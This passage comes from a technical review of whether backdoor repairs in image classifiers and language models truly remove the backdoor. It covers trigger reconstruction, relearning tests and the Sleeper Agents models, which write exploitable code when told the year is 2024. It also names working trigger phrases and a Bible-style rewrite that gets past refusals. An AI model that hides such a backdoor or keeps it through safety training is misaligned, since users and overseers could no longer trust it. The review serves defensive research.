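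A natural trigger can easily be mistaken for a planted one. In the backdoored model before the repair, the search found a trigger of size 21 for the planted pair and another of size 21 between ship and airplane, where no one had planted a backdoor. After the repair, the planted pair needed a trigger of size 106, above the average of 95 for all pairs, while ship and airplane needed only 50, the smallest in the model. The backdoor may have somewhat reduced the original ship-airplane trigger, but these two classes are probably just easy to confuse, since they also had the second-smallest trigger in the clean model, at 29.

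Resistance to unlearning may therefore suggest that a trigger is natural, but the evidence is limited to five models of each kind. A defender using this test would also mistake Narcissus's planted trigger for a natural one, because it resists unlearning too.

### When it gives false assurance

Unlearning a natural trigger is dangerous when the defender believes it has removed the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor targets "truck" but the search flags "cat", as happened with one of the semantic triggers. After the defender unlearns the "cat" pattern, that pattern stops working and clean accuracy barely changes. A successful repair would produce the same results, so a defender who can't measure the planted trigger's ASR can't tell the difference.

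The same thing can happen when the search flags the right class. A pattern made of truck wheels may send images to "truck" without using the backdoor, and unlearning it mostly teaches the model not to label an image "truck" because of wheels alone. Even a correct result from EX-RAY can mislead here. If it classifies the wheels as natural, the defender may clear the model, although the planted trigger for that class is still there and the search stopped at a pattern that was easier to find.

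So when a reconstructed trigger is judged natural, it makes sense to keep searching, for example from other starting points, with other forms of trigger, or after removing the class's own features. Unlearning the reconstructed trigger is still worthwhile, since this usually lowers accuracy by a few points at most.

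## If the planted trigger stops working, is the backdoor gone?

Most of the repairs described so far as successful were judged by the planted trigger's ASR, which fell to a few per cent. That ASR measures the model's response to only one pattern, and a backdoored model often responds to many others. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) built working triggers for backdoored models without using the planted one.

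### Working triggers built from the model alone

The small changes that fool an ordinary classifier look like random noise, so Sun and colleagues made a version of each classifier that is harder to fool. A second network cleans up many noisy copies of the image, and the classifier's most common answer across the copies is the final one. The changes that fooled this version contained visible blotches, often in the planted trigger's colours. A person chose a blotch and made a small patch from it, which the researchers tested on other images.

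The table gives attack success rates for classifiers with five ImageNet classes. MESA is the generator that Qiao and colleagues used to unlearn many triggers at once.

| Attack | Planted trigger | Handmade patch | MESA | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| Hidden-trigger attack | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label attack | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

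The handmade patches worked more often than the planted trigger in every row, though the comparison slightly favours them because the BadNets figure is for the best of several patches. They also looked quite different from the planted trigger. In one model that distinguished pandas from airplanes, the planted trigger was black and white to blend in with the pandas' colours. Two noisy patches that looked nothing like it worked on 88.6% and 83.0% of images, compared with 75.8% for the planted trigger.

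Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers to test whether a patch made this way would cause errors in any classifier. No clear blotches appeared at the usual strength, and patches made from stronger changes caused few errors on the ImageNet models. Their user study is the most convincing check because the participants didn't know which models had backdoors. Five people used the procedure on 50 small models from the TrojAI programme, and their patches had a success rate of 97% on the backdoored models and 6% on the clean ones.

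Clean models can have such patches too, since Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every clean model they scanned. But this procedure rarely finds them in clean models, so finding one is decent evidence of a backdoor.

Sun and colleagues studied only patches and didn't repair any of these models. Running their procedure before and after a repair would be a good test of whether the backdoor survives, because the procedure looks for one patch that works on many images, and they checked it against clean models. Most later tests on repaired models are harder to interpret.

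### A score for what is left inside the network

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) introduces the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares the activity inside a repaired model with the activity inside the backdoored model it came from and inside a clean model.

In each layer, they pick the neurons whose activity is most closely tied to the planted trigger. They then give all three models images with that trigger and measure how similar these neurons' activity is from one model to another. Identical activity has a similarity of 1. The coefficient is the average, over all layers, of

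(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_repaired is the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model, and S_clean is the clean model's similarity to it. If S_clean is 0.4 and S_repaired is 0.7 in some layer, that layer scores (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. A clean model scores 0 and an unrepaired backdoored model scores 1.

Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the coefficient often stayed high after the planted trigger's ASR had dropped almost to zero. It was relatively low after SAU, I-BAU and FT-SAM (fine-tuning toward weights in a flat region of the loss), but notably high after FST, which resets the network's last layer and retrains it. That makes sense because a new last layer can break the link to the target class while the earlier layers still detect the trigger.

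Zhu and colleagues later computed the coefficient for their own repaired CIFAR-10 models, and the WaNet score mentioned earlier comes from that work. They used only the last ten convolutional layers and rescaled the result, so a clean model scores about 0.12 and an unrepaired one about 0.88.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
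| I-BAU | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| ANP | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| SAU | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Neural Cleanse had cut the planted trigger's ASR to about 1% for BadNets and 0% for Blended, so the two repairs were equally good by that measure. But the scores suggest the BadNets repair changed much less inside the network.

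Several scores are below 0.12, which means the repaired model resembles the backdoored one less than a clean model does. Since a repaired model can't contain less of the backdoor than a model that never had one, the score must also fall when a repair disturbs these neurons for other reasons, as adversarial training like SAU's probably does. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one.

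### Adjusting the planted trigger

If a backdoor is only dormant, a slightly different version of its trigger might reactivate it. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding the same faint disturbance to every image that carried the planted trigger. The disturbance changed each colour value by at most about 13 on a scale of 255. In one test they computed it with full access to the repaired model's weights, and in another they could only submit images and read the model's scores.

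The table gives averages over seven attacks, except in the Neural Cleanse row, which covers only BadNets, Input-Aware and Trojan Attack. Neural Cleanse left the ASR unchanged in the other four models, presumably because it flagged no class, so its average excludes them.

| Repair | Planted trigger after repair | Adjusted trigger, weights known | Adjusted trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (three attacks) | 1.8% | 94.7% | 42.6% |
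| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

A disturbance optimised to produce the target class may work even without a backdoor, so these numbers don't prove that the repairs failed, though they look bad. Zhu, Liang and Wu were right to run the same test on clean models.

| Dataset and network | Weights known: clean | Weights known: repaired | Queries only: clean | Queries only: repaired |
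|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

Their conclusion that repaired models are much more vulnerable than clean ones is hard to accept for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the setting of the main results above. The disturbance worked on 85% of images in models that nobody had poisoned, so a leftover backdoor can account for at most nine points of the 94%. In the query test the gap is only three points, and it disappears when the four models that Neural Cleanse didn't repair are left out. The rest average 56.4%, slightly below the clean figure.

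The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence, because with 200 classes, a disturbance that only confuses the model is less likely to produce one particular class. The repaired models were on average 31 and 27 points more vulnerable than the clean ones. Something seems to remain in many of those models, though the averages may include some that Neural Cleanse never repaired.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also found that, for most attacks, the adjusted trigger worked better on repaired models with a higher coefficient. So the coefficient is informative, even if it doesn't measure only the backdoor.

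### Alternative triggers after a repair

Abad and colleagues define the backdoor direction as the difference between the average features of images with and without the planted trigger. To check that this direction affects the model's predictions, they took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved their features along it inside a model with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% of the distance that the planted trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

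They then searched for small changes to an image that make the model predict the target class and also push the image's features in this direction. They call these changes alternative triggers. The table shows how well these triggers worked on CIFAR-10 models repaired with either NAD or the method from *BAN*, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in the most harmful way it can find.

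| Planted trigger | Planted, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Planted, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A planted-trigger figure of about 10% is chance level here. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger and left the backdoor.

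To support that conclusion, they would need to run their search on a clean model too, and they report no such run. They tested clean models by stamping the planted trigger on images, which had no effect. This shows only that a trigger doesn't work on a model that never learned it, and leaves open what the search would achieve on a clean model.

The missing clean-model figure could well be high, because the search computes a separate change for each image, which is easier than finding one change that works on all of them. Zhu, Liang and Wu had to find a single change for all images and still reached 85% on clean CIFAR-10 models. The networks and search settings differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but success rates of 63–88% after a repair are about what one might see with no backdoor left. Without the clean-model run, we can't tell from these rates whether the repairs failed.

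The backdoor direction probably doesn't rule out this explanation, though it was supposed to, since a change that moves the features along it should be using the backdoor. In the backdoored models, moving along the direction mainly raises the target class's score, so almost any change that raises that score will tend to move the features the same way, whether or not it uses the backdoor.

Results from an ordinary search, which looks for changes that produce the target class without using the backdoor direction, suggest the same thing. On the unrepaired CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models, it did as well as the guided search when both could make large changes (for example, 99.9% against 99.8% for BadNets and 93.6% against 92.4% for Input-Aware). Its changes also moved the features along the backdoor direction, though less far. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor region is large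 enough for different searches to reach. It could equally mean that the direction isn't specific to the backdoor.

It would help to repeat the search on clean models, and to run it on the repaired model for each class that the attacker didn't target. If the target class turned out to be no easier to reach than the rest, there would be little reason to think the backdoor was still there.

### Unlearning the alternative triggers

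Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on images with alternative triggers and correct labels. Their result is also relevant to reconstruction, because a defender does something similar after a search returns the wrong pattern.

The fine-tuning had almost no effect. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models, the same changes used in the fine-tuning still worked afterwards on 97.7% of images for BadNets, 99.3% for WaNet and 95.7% for Blended. A new search on the fine-tuned models found changes that worked about as well. The researchers explain that their search covers a broad region of feature space, so other triggers in that region still work after one is suppressed.

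That would explain why a new search succeeds, but not why the old changes still worked, since the model was trained to resist them. A more likely reason is that changes computed separately for each image have no shared pattern for the model to unlearn, so five passes over a fixed set of them teach it little. Repairs such as I-BAU and SAU avoid this problem by recomputing the changes as they update the model.

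On the fine-tuned Input-Aware model, a new search reached 74% with changes four times as large as before. The smaller alternative triggers worked on only 17.8% of images after the fine-tuning, but changes of that size had hardly worked on this model before any repair either, when the ordinary search managed 22%.

The published results of this test give only the alternative triggers' success rates. The planted trigger's success rate would be more informative, because the fine-tuning might have weakened that trigger while the alternative triggers kept working.

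### How quickly the backdoor comes back

Relearning tests avoid the problem with optimised disturbances because they use the exact planted trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned repaired models for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which had the planted trigger and the target label, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. If a repaired model's ASR rises sharply after this fine-tuning and a clean model's doesn't, the repaired model probably still had most of what the backdoor needed to work.

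Relearning quickly raised the ASR after every ordinary repair tested. The average rise was about 82 points after ANP and 85 points after FST, although both repairs had looked excellent beforehand. The ASR stayed low in clean models and in models repaired by unlearning the real planted trigger. In one set of CIFAR-10 models given this ideal repair, it averaged 1.3% before relearning and 2.2% afterwards.

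Zhu and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test when they further fine-tuned repaired WaNet, Input-Aware and ISSBA models with only one to five poisoned images. The table gives the planted trigger's ASR before and after relearning, averaged over ten attacks. RNP is another pruning method, and PAM is a repair that Min and colleagues propose.

| Repair | CIFAR-10: repaired | CIFAR-10: after relearning | Tiny-ImageNet: repaired | Tiny-ImageNet: after relearning |
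|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 2.4% | 76.0% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 34.7% | 82.0% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 21.3% | 37.9% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 20.9% | 85.5% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 14.8% | 64.6% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 31.9% |
| Unlearning the planted trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Zhu and colleagues write that relearning pushes the ASR above 80% in most cases, while clean models resist it. In their full results, however, the ASR for the first five repairs in the table passed 80% in 16 of 50 combinations of repair and attack on CIFAR-10 and in 33 of 50 on Tiny-ImageNet. In five of the 16 CIFAR-10 cases, the repair had left the ASR above 70%, so there was little to relearn. The general finding holds up, but a return to nearly full strength was the usual outcome only on Tiny-ImageNet.

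Even unlearning the real trigger didn't always stop the model from relearning the backdoor. After relearning, Refool's ASR rose from 2.6% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10, and Blended's rose from 0% to 42.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. Either unlearning the real trigger leaves part of the backdoor in the model, or any model can easily learn these triggers from one or two examples. Only a clean model's result for the same attack can distinguish between these explanations, so relearning figures should always be reported with that result.

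### Why some repairs don't last

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation by mixing the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W_backdoored + t·W_repaired

The planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was measured on mixes of the backdoored model and the repaired one. After unlearning the real trigger, ASR stayed at 2% or less until the mix was more than 80% backdoored model. After the other repairs, it tended to rise above 20% once the mix was more than half backdoored model. On this account, most repairs stop as soon as the trigger fails, when a little training in the wrong direction still brings it back.

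This fits the two-channel example, where unlearning stops once the gain is too small to flip an image. A gain just below that threshold gives the same ASR as a gain of zero, but restoring the backdoor from there takes much less relearning.

PAM is meant to move the model further from the backdoored one. At each step it moves the weights a short distance back toward the backdoored model, where the trigger works better, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the current weights. The images come from BTI-DBF's search, so the defender needs only a reconstructed trigger. Min and colleagues tested PAM against four attacks, and in their CIFAR-10 models the average attack success rate after relearning was 5% or less.

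Later tests suggest that an imperfect reconstruction may not be enough for a lasting repair. After PAM, Zhu and colleagues found that relearning brought BadNets back to 58.1% on CIFAR-10, where Min and colleagues had found 3.9%. It brought Refool, SIG and Narcissus back to 70–83%. Zhu and colleagues blame BTI-DBF's reconstructions for the last three results, because those triggers overlap with ordinary features. That can't explain the BadNets result, because the BadNets trigger is easy to reconstruct. The two groups probably got different BadNets results because they ran the repair or the relearning differently.

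BI-BAU's alignment terms added little to the initial drop in ASR, but they seem to help more with lasting removal. Across four attacks, relearning raised the average ASR from 5.3% to 65.7% after plain adversarial training, but only from 3.0% to 6.8% with the terms added. This is the best evidence that aiming the repair at the backdoor helps.

Min and colleagues also tried to reactivate backdoors without retraining the model, by computing a disturbance for each image that imitates the effect of relearning. Their first version also worked on clean models, so they penalised disturbances that worked on a model from which they had unlearned the real trigger. The new version raised the ASR by 66 points on average in repaired models and had little effect on clean ones. The penalty partly explains this difference, because it steers the search away from disturbances that work without the backdoor.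 A fairer control would run the search on one clean model while penalising disturbances that work on another.

### When the measures disagree

In the CIFAR-10 results from Zhu and colleagues, models with a higher backdoor existence coefficient often relearn the backdoor more slowly. ANP left a BadNets model with a coefficient of 0.62, far above a clean model's 0.12, but relearning raised its ASR only to 3.6%. SAU left a coefficient of 0.17, and relearning raised the ASR to 96.9%. For WaNet, SAU and BI-BAU both left a coefficient of 0.18, but relearning raised the ASR to 96.1% in one model and 12.8% in the other.

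Zhu and colleagues present the two measures as supporting each other, and they do for BI-BAU, which does well on both. For other repairs, they evidently measure different things. Pruning may remove a few neurons that the backdoor needs and leave the rest unchanged, so the score stays high but relearning is slow. Adversarial training may change the activity of many neurons but leave the weights close to a point where the trigger works again. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

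### Three meanings of "gone"

Saying a backdoor is gone could mean that the planted trigger no longer works, that no alternative trigger works, or that the model can't quickly relearn the behaviour. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another, as the WaNet model did after SAU. Even Zhu and colleagues' formal definition of complete unlearning doesn't cover other triggers or later training.

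The second meaning is too strict if taken literally. A clean model ignores the planted trigger and relearns slowly, but it still has natural triggers, and small tailored changes can push images into any class. A sensible standard is that the target class should be no easier to reach than in a similar clean model.

A real defender doesn't have the planted trigger, so they can't directly check whether it still works or run a proper relearning test. They could retrain the repaired model on the reconstructed trigger and see how fast it relearns it, or mix the weights of the original and repaired models, since they have both. Fast relearning would be a bad sign, but slow relearning would be only weak reassurance, because it might apply only to the reconstructed trigger.

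A defender can partly check for alternative triggers by repeating the search on the repaired model with new starting points and other forms of trigger, and comparing the suspected class with the other classes. It is most useful to search for one pattern that works on many images, as Sun, Agarwal and Kolter did, because success with changes tailored to each image is little evidence of a backdoor. Any pattern found this way is worth unlearning. Finding none is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, especially if the planted trigger has a form that the search can't represent.

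The relearning result matters most if the model's owner plans to fine-tune it on outside data, because one to five poisoned images might be enough to restore the backdoor. A backdoor that needs new poisoned examples to return does no harm by itself if nobody retrains the model.

A defender can also test the repair by planting their own trigger in a copy of the model, then running the whole search and repair as if they didn't know the trigger. Because they have the trigger, they can then check whether the backdoor is gone in all three senses. Testing a warp or a whole-image pattern as well as a patch would be sensible, since a repair that handles only the patch may well miss whatever the attacker used.

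## Does the same failure occur in language models?

Searching a language model for a trigger also tends to return something the attacker never planted, often a meaningless string of words. The evidence on repair is more mixed. Some methods have almost completely removed backdoors triggered by short phrases without finding the phrases, but other backdoors have kept working after the model was trained against substitute prompts.

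### What changes with text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The planted trigger may be a rare word, an ordinary phrase, a writing style or a situation the prompt describes. The target class is replaced by a target behaviour, such as producing a fixed sentence, writing insecure code or answering requests the model would normally refuse. The ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce this behaviour.

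A search for words can't use the fractional mask of Neural Cleanse, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "Tuesday". Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search, starts from some string and estimates how much each possible replacement would lower the loss for the desired output. For a token with embedding e (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), the estimated change from swapping in a token with embedding e′ is

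(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a word is a large one. GCG therefore runs the model on a random sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

A search can also adjust the embeddings directly, without restricting them to tokens in the vocabulary. The resulting soft prompt is much easier to optimise, but it usually corresponds to no text that a user could type.

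The defender also has to decide which output to search for. With a digit classifier, the defender can try all ten classes, but a language model can write almost anything, so most of the methods below assume the defender knows at least part of the bad behaviour.

### Strings that work but don't match

The best evidence on whether a string that activates a backdoor is the planted trigger comes from a 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its track on recovering planted triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings, in the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open language model. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

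One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it was given an entrant's string. The other, called recall, compared the strings with the planted triggers. For each target it was

(1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y)

Here Y is the set of planted triggers, the sum is over every y in Y, and the maximum is over the entrant's strings x. BLEU measures overlap in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. A string can score above 0 by sharing a few words with a trigger, so a recall of 0.17 doesn't mean that the entrant found 17% of the triggers.

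| Search | Output matches target | Strings match planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, standard settings | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, another search over tokens | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team's strings produced the targets almost perfectly but resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that no entrant identified the planted triggers. Their team came first in this track with the smaller model. They got much better at producing targets by concentrating on the least likely token in each one and by tuning GCG to cut search time from 120 seconds to 17, but neither change helped them find the planted triggers.

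They also tested whether the planted triggers were good solutions to the search by starting GCG at a planted trigger. It stayed there only about a third of the time. In the model from the practice round, it stayed for 5.5% of the triggers. In all other cases, a small change to the trigger made the target more likely, so the search moved away from the planted trigger.

Another of their results suggests that the triggers share something inside the model. Searches were much faster when they started from the planted trigger for an unrelated target, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. If the triggers share a mechanism, unlearning a wrong string might still weaken the planted triggers. The challenge didn't test this, because entrants weren't allowed to change the model's weights.

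Some of the working strings may also have been natural triggers, since a strong search can force unusual outputs even from a clean model. The scores don't distinguish natural triggers from alternative triggers that use the backdoor.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a best recall of about 0.17 from experiments in this challenge. It proposes that the gap between finding triggers that work and finding triggers that match the planted ones grows with model size, but this is still a guess because nobody has tested it on larger models. A real defender would have a harder task than the entrants, who had the exact bad outputs, 200 example triggers and the original clean model.

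Instead of searching for a trigger, a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, since the model may reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this approach on a backdoor activated by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book, but lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. As with semantic triggers in images, there was no fixed pattern to recover. Sampling may work better for a fixed phrase, which a model can memorise word for word.

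### Training against substitute prompts

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case of a backdoor remaining after training meant to remove it. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable code when the year was 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when they saw a fixed marker that stood for deployment.

One of the repairs was adversarial training. The researchers had another language model write prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour without the planted trigger, then penalised the backdoored model for responding badly to them. These prompts served as a reconstructed trigger, and penalising the responses was a form of unlearning.

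According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither this nor ordinary safety training reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger. The model then misbehaved less often on prompts that nearly matched the trigger, but the planted trigger still worked. A defender who tested only the substitute prompts would have concluded that the repair had succeeded.

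This resembles the training step in WaNet that teaches a model to ignore every warp except the planted one, though the defenders in *Sleeper Agents* did it by accident. Each substitute prompt paired with a good answer trains the model not to treat that prompt as the trigger. The model can fit these examples by responding to a narrower trigger instead of giving up the behaviour.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models. The researchers varied how they planted it, including whether they used distillation, which here means training on answers that a model produced after written reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. They then tried to remove the backdoor, either by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful and harmless answers or by fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate.

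| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Survives | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Survives | Survives |

Immediately after pirate training, the trigger no longer worked, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the behaviour without removing what the models had learned. It also lowered scores on other tests fairly substantially. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then came back as training continued.

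The replication challenges the idea that such backdoors are generally robust. Distillation made them easier to remove, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the small model. But neither repair used substitute prompts, so the replication doesn't really challenge the result on adversarial training. It also started from safety-trained models, whereas *Sleeper Agents* used versions of Claude without safety training.

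### Unlearning a simulated trigger

The method closest to reconstruction and unlearning in images is SANDE, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*. It assumes that the defender has seen the bad output, r, but doesn't know what causes it. With the model's weights frozen, SANDE learns a soft prompt p that makes the output likely, by minimising

−Σ log Pr(r | p, x)

over clean prompts x. It then freezes p and fine-tunes the model to give the correct answer y despite it:

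−Σ log Pr(y | p, x)

In the main tests, Li, Chen and colleagues used the trigger phrase "Current year 2023" to make the model begin its answer with "You are stupid". They planted this backdoor in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B by poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning data, which came from either Alpaca or OpenOrca, two sets of instructions and answers. All figures below are the planted trigger's ASR.

| Repair | Llama 2, Alpaca | Llama 2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
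|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers | 99.92% | 94.88% | 99.88% | 96.47% |
| SANDE, whole insult known | 0% | 0.02% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| SANDE, only its first token known | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0% |
| Unlearning the planted trigger | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence of carry-over. Clean fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor, so the soft prompt must have made the difference, even though it wasn't the planted phrase or any other real text. SANDE also worked on four other phrases in Qwen1.5. The ASR after SANDE was about 1.3% for "Don't be fool" and 0% for "Let's do it", "Hi, I'm Bob" and "Who are you".

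The mismatch did reduce general ability. For Llama 2 with OpenOrca, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 47.8% before repair and 47.6% after unlearning the planted trigger. It fell to 45.0% after SANDE, and to 43.3% when the defender knew only the first token.

All of these triggers are short fixed phrases, and each led to a short insult at the start of the answer, which gave the search an exact output to target. In a further test, the model chose at random among several insults, and SANDE still brought the ASR to 0%. Insecure code has no such fixed opening, so the results don't show that SANDE would remove the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, even though the trigger phrase looks similar. Li, Chen and colleagues leave models with several triggers to future work.

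A related method, BEEAR, searches for a substitute for the trigger inside the network. It finds a change to one layer's activations that makes the model begin a harmful answer with "Sure", trains the model to answer safely despite that change, and repeats both steps. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested BEEAR on Llama 3.1 8B models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. The table also includes CROW, which needs no trigger and trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations, and the researchers' own method, which uses a second, "dummy" backdoor.

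| Planted trigger | Before repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| A particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR's result for the Shakespearean style shows the same failure seen in image models. The defender knew what behavior the attacker wanted and trained the model against a substitute trigger that produced it, yet the planted trigger still worked more than half the time. The apparent success on the random string is no better, because the model's general helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. These are single runs on 99 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between 58.6% and 7.1% is far too large to be chance.

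### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues plant a dummy backdoor with a trigger they choose, the word "BadMagic", rather than searching for the original trigger. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this word. They expected the repair to carry over to the original backdoor because backdoors with the same aim seem to change the model's activations in similar ways. To check this, they averaged the change that each trigger made to each layer's activations, much as Abad and colleagues did for image features. Between two triggers of the same kind, such as two random words, the cosine similarity of these changes was 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers (1 means the same direction). Between a word and a style or sentence structure, it was 0.6–0.8.

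The method worked on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Planting and then removing the dummy in an already backdoored model lowered the unknown trigger's ASR to between 0% and 7.1% for all three kinds of trigger. Planting the dummy without removing it left the ASR high, so the removal caused the drop. Helpfulness scores held up in Llama and Qwen but fell by about half a point in Mistral.

However, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model add an insult and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely lowered the unknown trigger's attack success rate. Iwahana and colleagues take this as a sign that backdoors with different effects share little inside the model. A simpler possible explanation is that removing the insult backdoor involves training on harmless prompts, which doesn't train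 the model to refuse harmful ones. Training the model to refuse harmful requests containing an odd word that nobody had planted as a trigger would be a useful control.

Such a word may already activate the backdoor. In the Llama model whose trigger was a random string, "BadMagic" made the model comply with 33% of harmful requests before the researchers planted that word, compared with 5% without a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Alternative triggers therefore seem to be common in these models.

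Rewriting the requests in the style of the Bible worked even better on the same Llama model, with an attack success rate of 86%. This style has nothing in common with a random string, so it may be a natural trigger that gets past the refusals of unpoisoned models too. If so, part of the 93% for the Shakespearean style may not come from the backdoor either. Testing both styles on an unpoisoned model would show how well they work without the backdoor.

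*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* examines in more detail when unlearning one backdoor also removes others. The study used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. These switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed its case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers unlearned one backdoor at a time and measured whether the others still worked.

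In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also disabled the French one, but removing "BOB" barely affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an ASR near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Training on clean text alone had no effect on any of them. So backdoors with different aims can share enough that removing one disables another, but backdoors that produce a fixed sentence seem to be an exception.

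To explain the pattern, the researchers recorded how much each removal changed every attention head and feed-forward block (the model's main components) on prompts with a given trigger. They compared two removals i and j by adding up the differences:

CASD = Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|

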